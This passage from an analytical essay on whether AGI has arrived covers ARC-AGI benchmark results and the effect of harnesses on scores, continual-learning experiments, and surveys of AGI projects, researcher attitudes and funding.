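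The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder rules. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, GPT-5.2 then scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles with software from the company Poetiq, compared with 60 per cent for the average human test-taker. In February, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 72.9 per cent on hidden puzzles, using a program that generated many candidate answers and judged between them at a cost of $38.99 a puzzle. By December a system that ran without internet access had reached 91.25 per cent.

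These scores are weaker evidence of generality than they seem, because narrow systems can solve some of the puzzles too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the example pairs. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. It scored 44 per cent on the first version but only 7 per cent on the second. Neither program could hold a conversation, so solving such puzzles does not show that a system is general, although failing them is good evidence that it lacks something.

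### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe what the player receives: a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. A simplified game might go like this:

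1. The player presses a key and a blue block moves, so the block is probably what the player controls.
2. The block touches a red cross, and a small pattern in the corner of the screen makes a quarter turn.
3. The block reaches a white square, but nothing happens. The square has a pattern on it that differs from the one in the corner.
4. The player goes back to the cross until the two patterns match, then returns to the square. The level ends.

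The next level might add a second cross that changes the pattern's colour. A player who understood the first level has only the new cross to work out, while one who got through by luck still has to work out the first level's rules too.

The score rewards players for needing few actions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on the system that Zeng and colleagues built, gives the formula. If a typical first-time human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent finishes it in *a*, the agent's credit for that level is

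min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)²)

Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. If an agent matches the human on the first level of a three-level game, takes twice as many actions on the second, and never finishes the third, it earns 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points out of a possible 6, or 25 per cent. A further rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. Only actions in the game count, as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, so an agent may reason for as long as its budget allows.

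The best model at launch scored 0.51 per cent on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations. The table shows how quickly this changed, with December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A provider adapter is a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

| Results reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
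| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Astra also turned the games into compact symbolic world models, expressing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. In the game above, one such rule might be "touch cross → turn pattern 90°". These results are the best evidence that Astra is a general learner, because it had to discover the rules of the hidden games by playing them.

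### Which of Astra's scores counts

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores led to an argument about what ARC Prize had measured. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports, including her own outlet's, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapter also preserves Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

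ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Going from medium to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when the effort was set to none. A likely explanation is that under the standard harness Astra lacked its earlier reasoning and had to work out much of each game repeatedly, and that extra effort partly made up for the loss. Consistent with this, the best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run, and the adapter runs used about half as many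 tokens where both harnesses succeeded.

Harnesses had already raised earlier models' scores substantially. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent inside NVIDIA's harness. Zeng and colleagues reached 95 per cent with Sol and 99 per cent with two Claude models. Their harness has the model write the game's rules as a program, which, unlike rules in prose, can be checked automatically against the record of past moves. The model revises the program whenever it gets a move wrong. But the games were public, so developers could study them while designing their harnesses. Zeng and colleagues also used another model or a higher effort setting to replay every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

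Those harnesses supplied a method that people had designed, whereas OpenAI's adapter supplies only a memory of Astra's own reasoning. The higher score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember why they made one move when they make the next, and ARC Prize did not ask its human players to forget. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. With that harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol, a very large improvement in two months.

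Even a perfect score leaves some room for the view that Astra has only trained skills. Chollet's formula divides by a system's prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves made in the game, so it isn't adjusted for what Astra learned in training. The score also excludes computing costs, which were about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games in the best adapter run. Developers can also train a model on games that resemble the hidden ones. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) found that pretraining on more games helped a much smaller system play games it had not seen. If Astra's developers did something similar, the hidden games were less new to Astra than to the people it beat. The skill Astra acquired would still be broad, because it would include finding out how an unfamiliar game works.

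### The offline competitions

GPT-6 Astra and Claude cannot enter ARC Prize's annual competitions because entries run without internet access and winners must publish their code (ARC Prize, 2026). The rules also limit computing power. For ARC-AGI-2, entrants get four modest graphics processors for 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM, could generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid in that time, enough for one long attempt but not two. For ARC-AGI-3, entrants get a single processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

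In the 2026 results, released on 4 December, Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25 per cent, and that four teams passed the 85 per cent target. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to the test tasks as it works on them.

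An earlier version of Tufa Labs' system, called The Duck, won a milestone prize in June, and ARC Prize (2026) describes how it worked. It used Qwen 3.6, another open LLM with 27 billion parameters, and treated each game as a programming problem. Software turned the game's state into Python variables. The model reasoned about them, wrote and ran code, took an action, checked the result and repeated the process. It could view the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, and zoom in on parts of it. When the record of the game grew too long, the system dropped the oldest messages.

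Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. It credited its progress to better base models and to the use of images. The third-placed entry in June could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but it got its best score with that feature switched off. Both results fit Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that building in human ideas about a problem often gets in the way.

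Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper prize with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that history with code. The Duck threw away its oldest messages and still won in June, so a complete record is not essential, but both teams had to decide how the model would keep track of a long game.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The foundation's stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, which a test can no longer do once machines pass it. A sceptic could still complain that the foundation makes a new test whenever a machine passes the old one. By the foundation's own definition, however, the gap will have closed if it one day cannot find any skill that people acquire more efficiently than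 machines.

### Learning that lasts

Everything an agent needs to learn about a game in ARC-AGI-3 is useful only for that game, and the test ends too soon to show whether the agent would remember it a month later. Sutton and Javed's main complaint about LLMs is that they do not keep learning over the long term. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests this complaint directly.

The agents work through a series of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from the first version of ARC. Each rule returns after gaps with a new grid, so an agent can reuse what it learned about the rule but not its earlier answer. An agent uses one point for each example pair it looks at and one for each wrong answer, and failing a puzzle uses the full budget of 16 points. An agent that solves a puzzle after looking at two examples and giving one wrong answer has used 3 points, or about 19 per cent of its budget.

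After the series, Lenton and colleagues stop the agent from learning any more and give it two tests. One has new puzzles based on the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They compare its spending with that of an identical agent that had its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (spending without memory − spending with memory) ÷ spending without memory

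If the agent without memory uses 40 per cent of its budget on average and the one with memory uses 30 per cent, the share saved is a quarter.

| What the agent keeps | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: whatever notes it chooses to make | None measurable | None measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: a plain store of the examples it paid for | 44% | None measurable |
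| GPT-6 Luna: programs that it had instructions to write, check and reuse | 62–72% | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B: changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The first row is typical of unmodified harnesses. Most of the agents, including those that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, made no measurable savings on either test, even though they had been told in their instructions that the tasks would recur. Some failures had simple causes. In one harness, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every task, but the software gave it only six notes at a time and selected them before receiving the task, so the model got the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. Fan and Lan found similarly weak connections between mechanisms in LLM agents generally.

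Better instructions fixed the problem for familiar rules but not for new ones. A program that solves one puzzle does not solve another, but the rules share many building blocks, which the agents could in principle have stored. Training Qwen's weights did help with new rules. Qwen attempted the puzzles, the stronger GLM model showed what it would have done in the same position, and training moved Qwen towards GLM's answers.

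Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the harness, compared with 31 in a plain question-and-answer loop. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles. When Lenton and colleagues trained it on two users' puzzles, with 50 rules instead of 25, the saving on new rules rose to 40 per cent. Doubling the number of users again brought no further improvement.

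Brockman thinks it makes little difference whether a model's memory is in its weights or in its notes. This experiment partly supports him on repeated tasks, where good notes saved even more than training did, but it supports Sutton on new tasks, where only changing the weights produced a skill that carried over. The evidence is limited because most of the runs used fairly small models, and because Qwen learned from a stronger teacher rather than from its own successes and failures, as Sutton wants models to do. A model as strong as Astra might write more general notes.

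*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* measures sample efficiency in a small system that plays ARC-AGI-3 games. Within 380 actions, a program that explored without a world model finished the first level in 13 per cent of runs. Adding a pretrained world model with fixed weights raised this to 19 per cent, and updating the model after every move raised it to 40 per cent. With 1,000 actions, the figures were 32, 34 and 46 per cent, so learning during play helped most when experience was scarce. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, yet it usually needed fewer actions than a person. A large model can apparently make up for fixed weights with reasoning and memory, at least within one game.

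### Results outside ARC

The ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues covers a much wider range of abilities, each worth up to 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues published these results for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
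| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Lenton and colleagues found the same weakness by a very different method. GPT-5 is well behind the current frontier, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the score for reasoning about new problems would now be higher. They provide little evidence about long-term memory, because the adapter preserves reasoning during a game but not from one month to the next.

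In September the AGI Society compared Astra's known results with the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test, and no direct results for Astra on several of the abilities it listed. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, two other tests of practical work with software.

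A lower percentage may just mean a harder test, so these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that Astra is worse at office work than at mathematics. But few people could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, while operating a computer is an ordinary skill. A person with Astra's mathematical ability would be very unlikely to fail more than a quarter of a set of computer tasks. One would expect this unevenness if skill depends heavily on training, because automatic rewards are much easier to set up for mathematics than for loosely defined work.

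The mathematical achievements of 2026 are nevertheless hard to explain as reproduction of the training data. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. No human text contained these proofs, so the models must have contributed something new.

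That is evidence of originality, but less so of generality. Deep Blue was also better than any person, but only at chess. ARC Prize's organisers describe the achievement fairly narrowly, as an ability to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, though they think it draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. The AGI Society adds that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable model than Astra. Abilities spread across several systems are not evidence that any one of them is general.

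### Which disagreements are about facts

Critics of the claim that AGI has arrived accept most of these results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Jensen Huang's announcement by referring to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Someone else might choose a threshold of five, but whether a model can do a given task is a matter of fact. Another advantage of the test is that Marcus published it before Astra existed.

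Goertzel complains that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. As a claim about AI in general, this seems wrong after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Astra did not produce that proof. The creative spark he finds missing is a vague standard, but ARC-AGI-4 may make it more precise. Bach's objection to how much LLMs have to read is mostly about definitions. It would become a factual claim if he predicted that LLMs must fail at something a more compact system could learn.

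| Disagreement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did AGI arrive with the first LLMs? | Definition | Whether being able to attempt almost any request is enough, or the system must also do well |
| Does a model need to learn from little data? | Definition | Whether intelligence means efficiency or ability |
| Must an AGI have a body, or do physical work? | Definition | Whether the standard is the mind or the job |
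| Is 62.7 or 99.9 per cent Astra's real score? | Mostly definition | Whether "the system" includes its memory |
| Do a model's skills extend to tasks unlike its training? | Fact | How quickly performance falls as tasks become less familiar |
| Can notes replace changes to the weights? | Fact | Whether an agent that keeps notes gets better at new tasks |

A laboratory could test the first of the factual questions by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes games and grid puzzles, as far as these can be filtered out. Both would then play the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. If the model without the practice did nearly as well, its ability must have come from elsewhere, as would be expected of general intelligence. If it fell to Sol's level, Astra's success would look more like a trained skill. The filtering would be imperfect and the experiment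 expensive, but the laboratories already train smaller models to forecast the results of large ones, and could begin with those.

Outsiders could run a cheaper version without access to the training data. They would invent a kind of task with no public examples and give it to people and models at the same time. They would then compare how quickly each improved rather than their first scores, because a good first score might mean only that the task was less new than its inventors thought.

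Answering the question about notes requires an experiment like that of Lenton and colleagues, but with a frontier model, real work and several months. One copy of the model would start afresh every day, a second would keep notes, and a third would keep notes and also update its weights. Human beginners would do the same job. All of them would then be tested on tasks that had not come up before. If the copy that only kept notes improved on those tasks about as much as the people did, Brockman would be right. If the copy that updated its weights was the only one to improve that much, Sutton and Javed would have identified something that current models lack.

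## Was the goal abandoned, sidelined or revived?

The camps also disagree about their field's history. The researchers who adopted the name AGI felt that mainstream AI had given up on general intelligence. Brooks, who was part of that mainstream, insists that it never did. People at the frontier laboratories often say they led the revival of an aim that others had dropped.

The accounts differ in what they imply about who has worked on the goal, how much money they had and what they achieved. In this table, "sidelined" means that some researchers kept working on general intelligence while most of the field ignored them.

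| Evidence | If abandoned | If sidelined | If revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Almost none with the general goal | A steady number, mostly small | Growing numbers, some very large |
| Money | Next to none | Far less than specialised work gets | A large share of spending on AI |
| Publications | The subject disappears | Separate venues with few outside readers | The subject returns to the main venues |
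| Careers | People leave and nobody replaces them | People stay, at some cost to themselves | Ambitious people join openly |
| Ideas | Later systems owe nothing to the older work | The older ideas develop within a small group | Leading systems use the older ideas |

More than one account can be right, because they may describe different decades or different groups of people.

### Counting the projects

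*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project, and found 45 in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

To qualify, a project had to call its goal AGI or be trying to build something that counts as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed a public update, such as a paper or a blog post, from the previous three years. The update did not have to show technical progress, and a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

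The rise from 45 to 72 looks like rapid growth, but it came almost entirely from better searching. In 2020 the team also looked through Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then recounted 2017 with what they had learned:

| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in a private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
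| At least partly in a university | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| About 15 full-time staff or fewer | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| About 50 full-time staff or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Using only the 2017 search methods, the 2020 survey would have found 46 projects, one more than in 2017. Most were tiny, and some were one person's hobby. One would expect a stable number of such projects if the goal had been sidelined. The figure of 37 countries also overstates the field's size, because it includes every partner country. The projects had their main base in 23 countries, and Europe's Human Brain Project alone had a presence in 19.

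The survey is evidence against the claim that researchers abandoned the goal. Soar, ACT-R and Cyc were all still active in 2020. Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984, during the boom in expert systems, to give computers common-sense knowledge.

The fall in university projects is more worrying for the older programmes. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute it mainly to the departure of project leaders. Pat Langley and Joscha Bach took other posts, and their architectures, Icarus and MicroPsi, became inactive. SNePS also became inactive when Stuart Shapiro, who led it, retired. These projects had not trained many successors, and several of the remaining academic projects also had senior leaders.

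Still, researchers do not always leave the field when their projects end. Alexey Potapov's AIDEUS was on the 2017 list and inactive by 2020, but Potapov went on to help design Hyperon's programming language. A researcher who had worked on NARS developed another project, ANSNA. Hutter, whom the survey lists as the leader of AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out of their survey any project that worked only on deep learning, unless it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine, and they would have swamped the rest. DeepMind and OpenAI qualified, and were two of the four large projects. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were attempts to simulate brains. Google Brain did not qualify, because Fitzgerald and colleagues judged that it focused on narrow AI, yet its researchers had helped to invent the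 transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. This matters for the question of revival because the survey measures declared aims, which turned out to be a poor guide to where general-purpose systems would come from.

Later lists have the same difficulty. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), some leading companies had become more explicit that AGI was their ultimate goal. The website Keep the Future Human lists such companies' statements, including one from Hassabis that Google agreed, when it bought DeepMind, that DeepMind would keep pursuing general AI. But it also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, prefers "powerful AI", and has not explicitly said that he wants to build it. On a strict reading of the 2020 rule, Anthropic might not count as an AGI project, even though it is a leading AI laboratory.

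It is just as easy to make the opposite error and count projects that only claim to work on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 further projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it, and they suspected that some were using the term to get attention. Anyone repeating the survey now would have far more projects to check, since GitHub has 5.6 million open-source AI projects, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

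### What AI researchers say they want

A revival inside a few companies might not have spread to the rest of the field. The best-known evidence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

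*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a finding that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also quotes a finding that 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23 per cent put pursuing AGI first.

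The 76 per cent were giving an opinion about a method. Fortune (2025) reported the result as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs. LeCun and Sutton both want to build very capable machines, and both could have been among the 76 per cent. The result therefore shows that most respondents doubted the laboratories' method, but not that they had given up on the goal.

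The 23 per cent is also hard to interpret, because respondents had to choose between two aims they could hold at the same time. Someone who wanted AGI, but only if it was safe, would probably have chosen the other answer. Even so, nearly a quarter is a large minority for a goal the field had supposedly abandoned. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and 70 per cent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place.

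Another part of the survey supports Brooks. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 89 per cent thought work on human-level reasoning was valuable or essential, and 92 per cent thought the same of work on reasoning in particular domains. Most therefore valued both general and specialised work.

These percentages call for some caution because respondents could skip whole topics. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the AGI figures may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

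The survey also predates GPT-6 Astra. The panel published its report in March 2025, about eighteen months earlier. Some respondents might now change their answer because of Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Others might reply that developers achieved this by adding reinforcement learning, tools and better memory, not just by scaling.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, published a year later but with older answers, from June and July 2024. They invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 per cent. When asked what single thing about AI worried them most, respondents most often named malicious use, misuse and misinformation, and only 3 per cent named risks to human existence. This suggests that most researchers were thinking about existing systems, although someone can work towards AGI without worrying about extinction.

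Forecasts suggest some change in attitude before that. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This shift suggests that ChatGPT and its rivals had made the goal seem less remote. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this series of surveys treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, but the forecasts are evidence of researchers' attitudes even if they prove wrong. None of these surveys covers researchers' views since the 2026 models appeared.

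### Papers and money

Brooks counted about 25 papers a year in the AGI community's journal and conference combined. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers to find people to survey, covering work in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing that appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. That is more than 10,000 a year, roughly 400 times as many. If the goal revived, it did so almost entirely outside the venues its supporters had created for it.

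How many of those 10,000 papers were still about a single task depends on whether we classify them by their systems or their aims. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 30 train a system from scratch for one task, 40 adapt a general-purpose model to one task, and 30 try to improve general-purpose models themselves. The share of task-specific work is then 30 per cent by system and 70 per cent by aim. When Nilsson complained about performance programs in 1995, the two figures would have been nearly the same, because a researcher with a narrow aim had to build a narrow system. Now a hospital that wants only to find errors in its records may start with an LLM. General-purpose tools can therefore spread through the field even if most researchers do not share the goal of general intelligence.

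Funding has changed more sharply. The older programmes attracted little investment. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) observes that no cognitive architecture had shown enough commercial promise to win wide adoption or much funding. PitchBook (2024), which tracks venture capital, put investment in what it classes as AGI research at $66.5 million in one of the years from 2018 to 2024 and at more than $16 billion in another.

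Beyond venture capital, American and Chinese technology companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and staff in the three years after ChatGPT's release, increasingly with AGI as the stated goal, according to Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025). Spending has continued to climb. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026), shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year.

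By comparison, LeCun's company AMI raised $1.03 billion, one of the largest sums behind any alternative to scaling LLMs. If "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, AMI's funding is about 0.5% of that. But it is more than PitchBook's annual total for all AGI research in at least three of the seven years it covers. The alternatives have become a smaller part of a much larger effort, though the best-funded of them has far more money than any cognitive architecture ever had.

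Not all of the companies' spending is evidence of commitment to AGI. Much of the hardware runs models for paying customers, who would want them even if nobody were trying to match the human mind. Fortune also points out that forecasts of AGI's early arrival help justify the investment, so companies may sometimes adopt the goal because of the investment.

The money may in turn affect researchers who don't share the goal. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report that Brooks chaired, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. Only 36 per cent of the survey's participants answered this set of questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer. Their answers were also about hype in general, not just hype about AGI.

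### Influence or resemblance

Frontier systems contain many things that researchers in the older programmes wanted, including search, memory, tools and symbolic models. This would be stronger evidence of a revival if the developers had got the ideas from those programmes. Showing this requires a link, such as a person who moved from an older programme to a frontier developer, a citation, or a developer's account of where an idea came from.

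The link between AGI research and LLMs is clearest in reinforcement learning, which Sutton taught Silver and which developers now use to train LLMs. But the methods became famous through programs that each played a single game, so LLM training draws on narrow AI as much as on Sutton's hopes for general agents.

The mathematical theory of intelligence has also shaped how some people at Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, think about their goal. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg wrote with twelve others, uses universal AI, the theory that grew out of AIXI, as the endpoint on a scale of machine intelligence. It also credits Solomonoff with first discussing the runaway growth that might follow if AI improved itself.

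The theory is much harder to find in the models. On the same paper's estimates, most of the growth in the effective computing power available to AI came from engineering and money. Each year, cheaper hardware multiplies this power by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5, and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11, or three and a half doublings. Better algorithms account for a little over one and a half of those doublings, and the paper attributes these gains mainly to many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer.

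The transformer also came from outside the AGI community. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 while working on machine translation, a specialised task. Neural networks in general have a better claim to be part of the original programme, since they were one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal. It would therefore be wrong to treat LLMs as an outside approach that took over a goal belonging to symbolic AI.

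LLMs use specialised software much as Nilsson foresaw, but there is little sign that his work influenced their developers. Once a model can write text, having it write a request to a calculator is a fairly obvious step, and developers could easily have taken it without reading Nilsson.

Some designers of LLM agents openly borrowed memory mechanisms from Soar or LIDA, while many others reinvented similar ones. The researchers who built cognitive architectures were never completely separate from the mainstream. Laird, for example, contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on cognitive science.

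Symbolic models are the strangest case. In the AAAI survey, 62 per cent of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Astra uses symbolic models when it plays unfamiliar games, but it writes them itself, whereas Soar's programmers had to supply many of its rules. Whether this proves the 62 per cent right depends on whether "techniques" means what people build into a system or what the system does. The older work may also have had an indirect influence, because the text that LLMs learn from includes a great deal of logic and programming, some of it by AI researchers, though the effect would be hard to measure.

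### The word and the questions

Companies may have revived the term "AGI" without taking up the research questions once associated with it. Bloomberg describes AGI as a formerly fringe idea that now guides research plans, marketing and policy debates. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these matters most.

By early 2025 the term "AGI" had spread widely, but many of the problems that the older programmes had studied remained unsolved in frontier systems, despite several years of heavy investment. The Decoder reports that an AAAI panel found that current systems had trouble with long-term planning, could not learn continually, and had nothing like a person's structured memory of past events. They were also weak at reasoning about causes and at dealing with the physical world. These shortcomings closely match the topics of the older programmes, including Sutton's work on continual learning,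 Soar's episodic memory and AERA's models of causes.

That is less true now. LLM agents can carry out much longer tasks, and investors have funded new companies devoted to continual learning and world models. The laboratories may have taken up these questions because their products kept failing in the same places, rather than out of loyalty to the older programmes. The questions are still active research topics, even if the motive is commercial.

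The question of what intelligence is, and why a particular design should produce it, has benefited least from the renewed interest in AGI. Newell wanted a program that would explain how people think, and Hutter wanted an equation from which learning and planning would follow. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues that even projects dedicated to AGI seldom start from an explicit theory of what it requires. A laboratory can manage without such a theory as long as each model scores better than the last. Developers have simulated many features of intelligence without the precise descriptions that the Dartmouth proposers had in mind.

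The answer depends partly on which goal is meant. For building a general-purpose machine, the evidence fits a long period on the margins, when small groups continued with little money, followed by a revival that began in a few companies in the 2010s and became enormous in the 2020s. The goal of explaining general intelligence is still better described as "sidelined". "Abandoned" describes neither goal, though it may describe what happened in many individual careers. The AAAI report says that before deep learning took off, even many machine-learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence".
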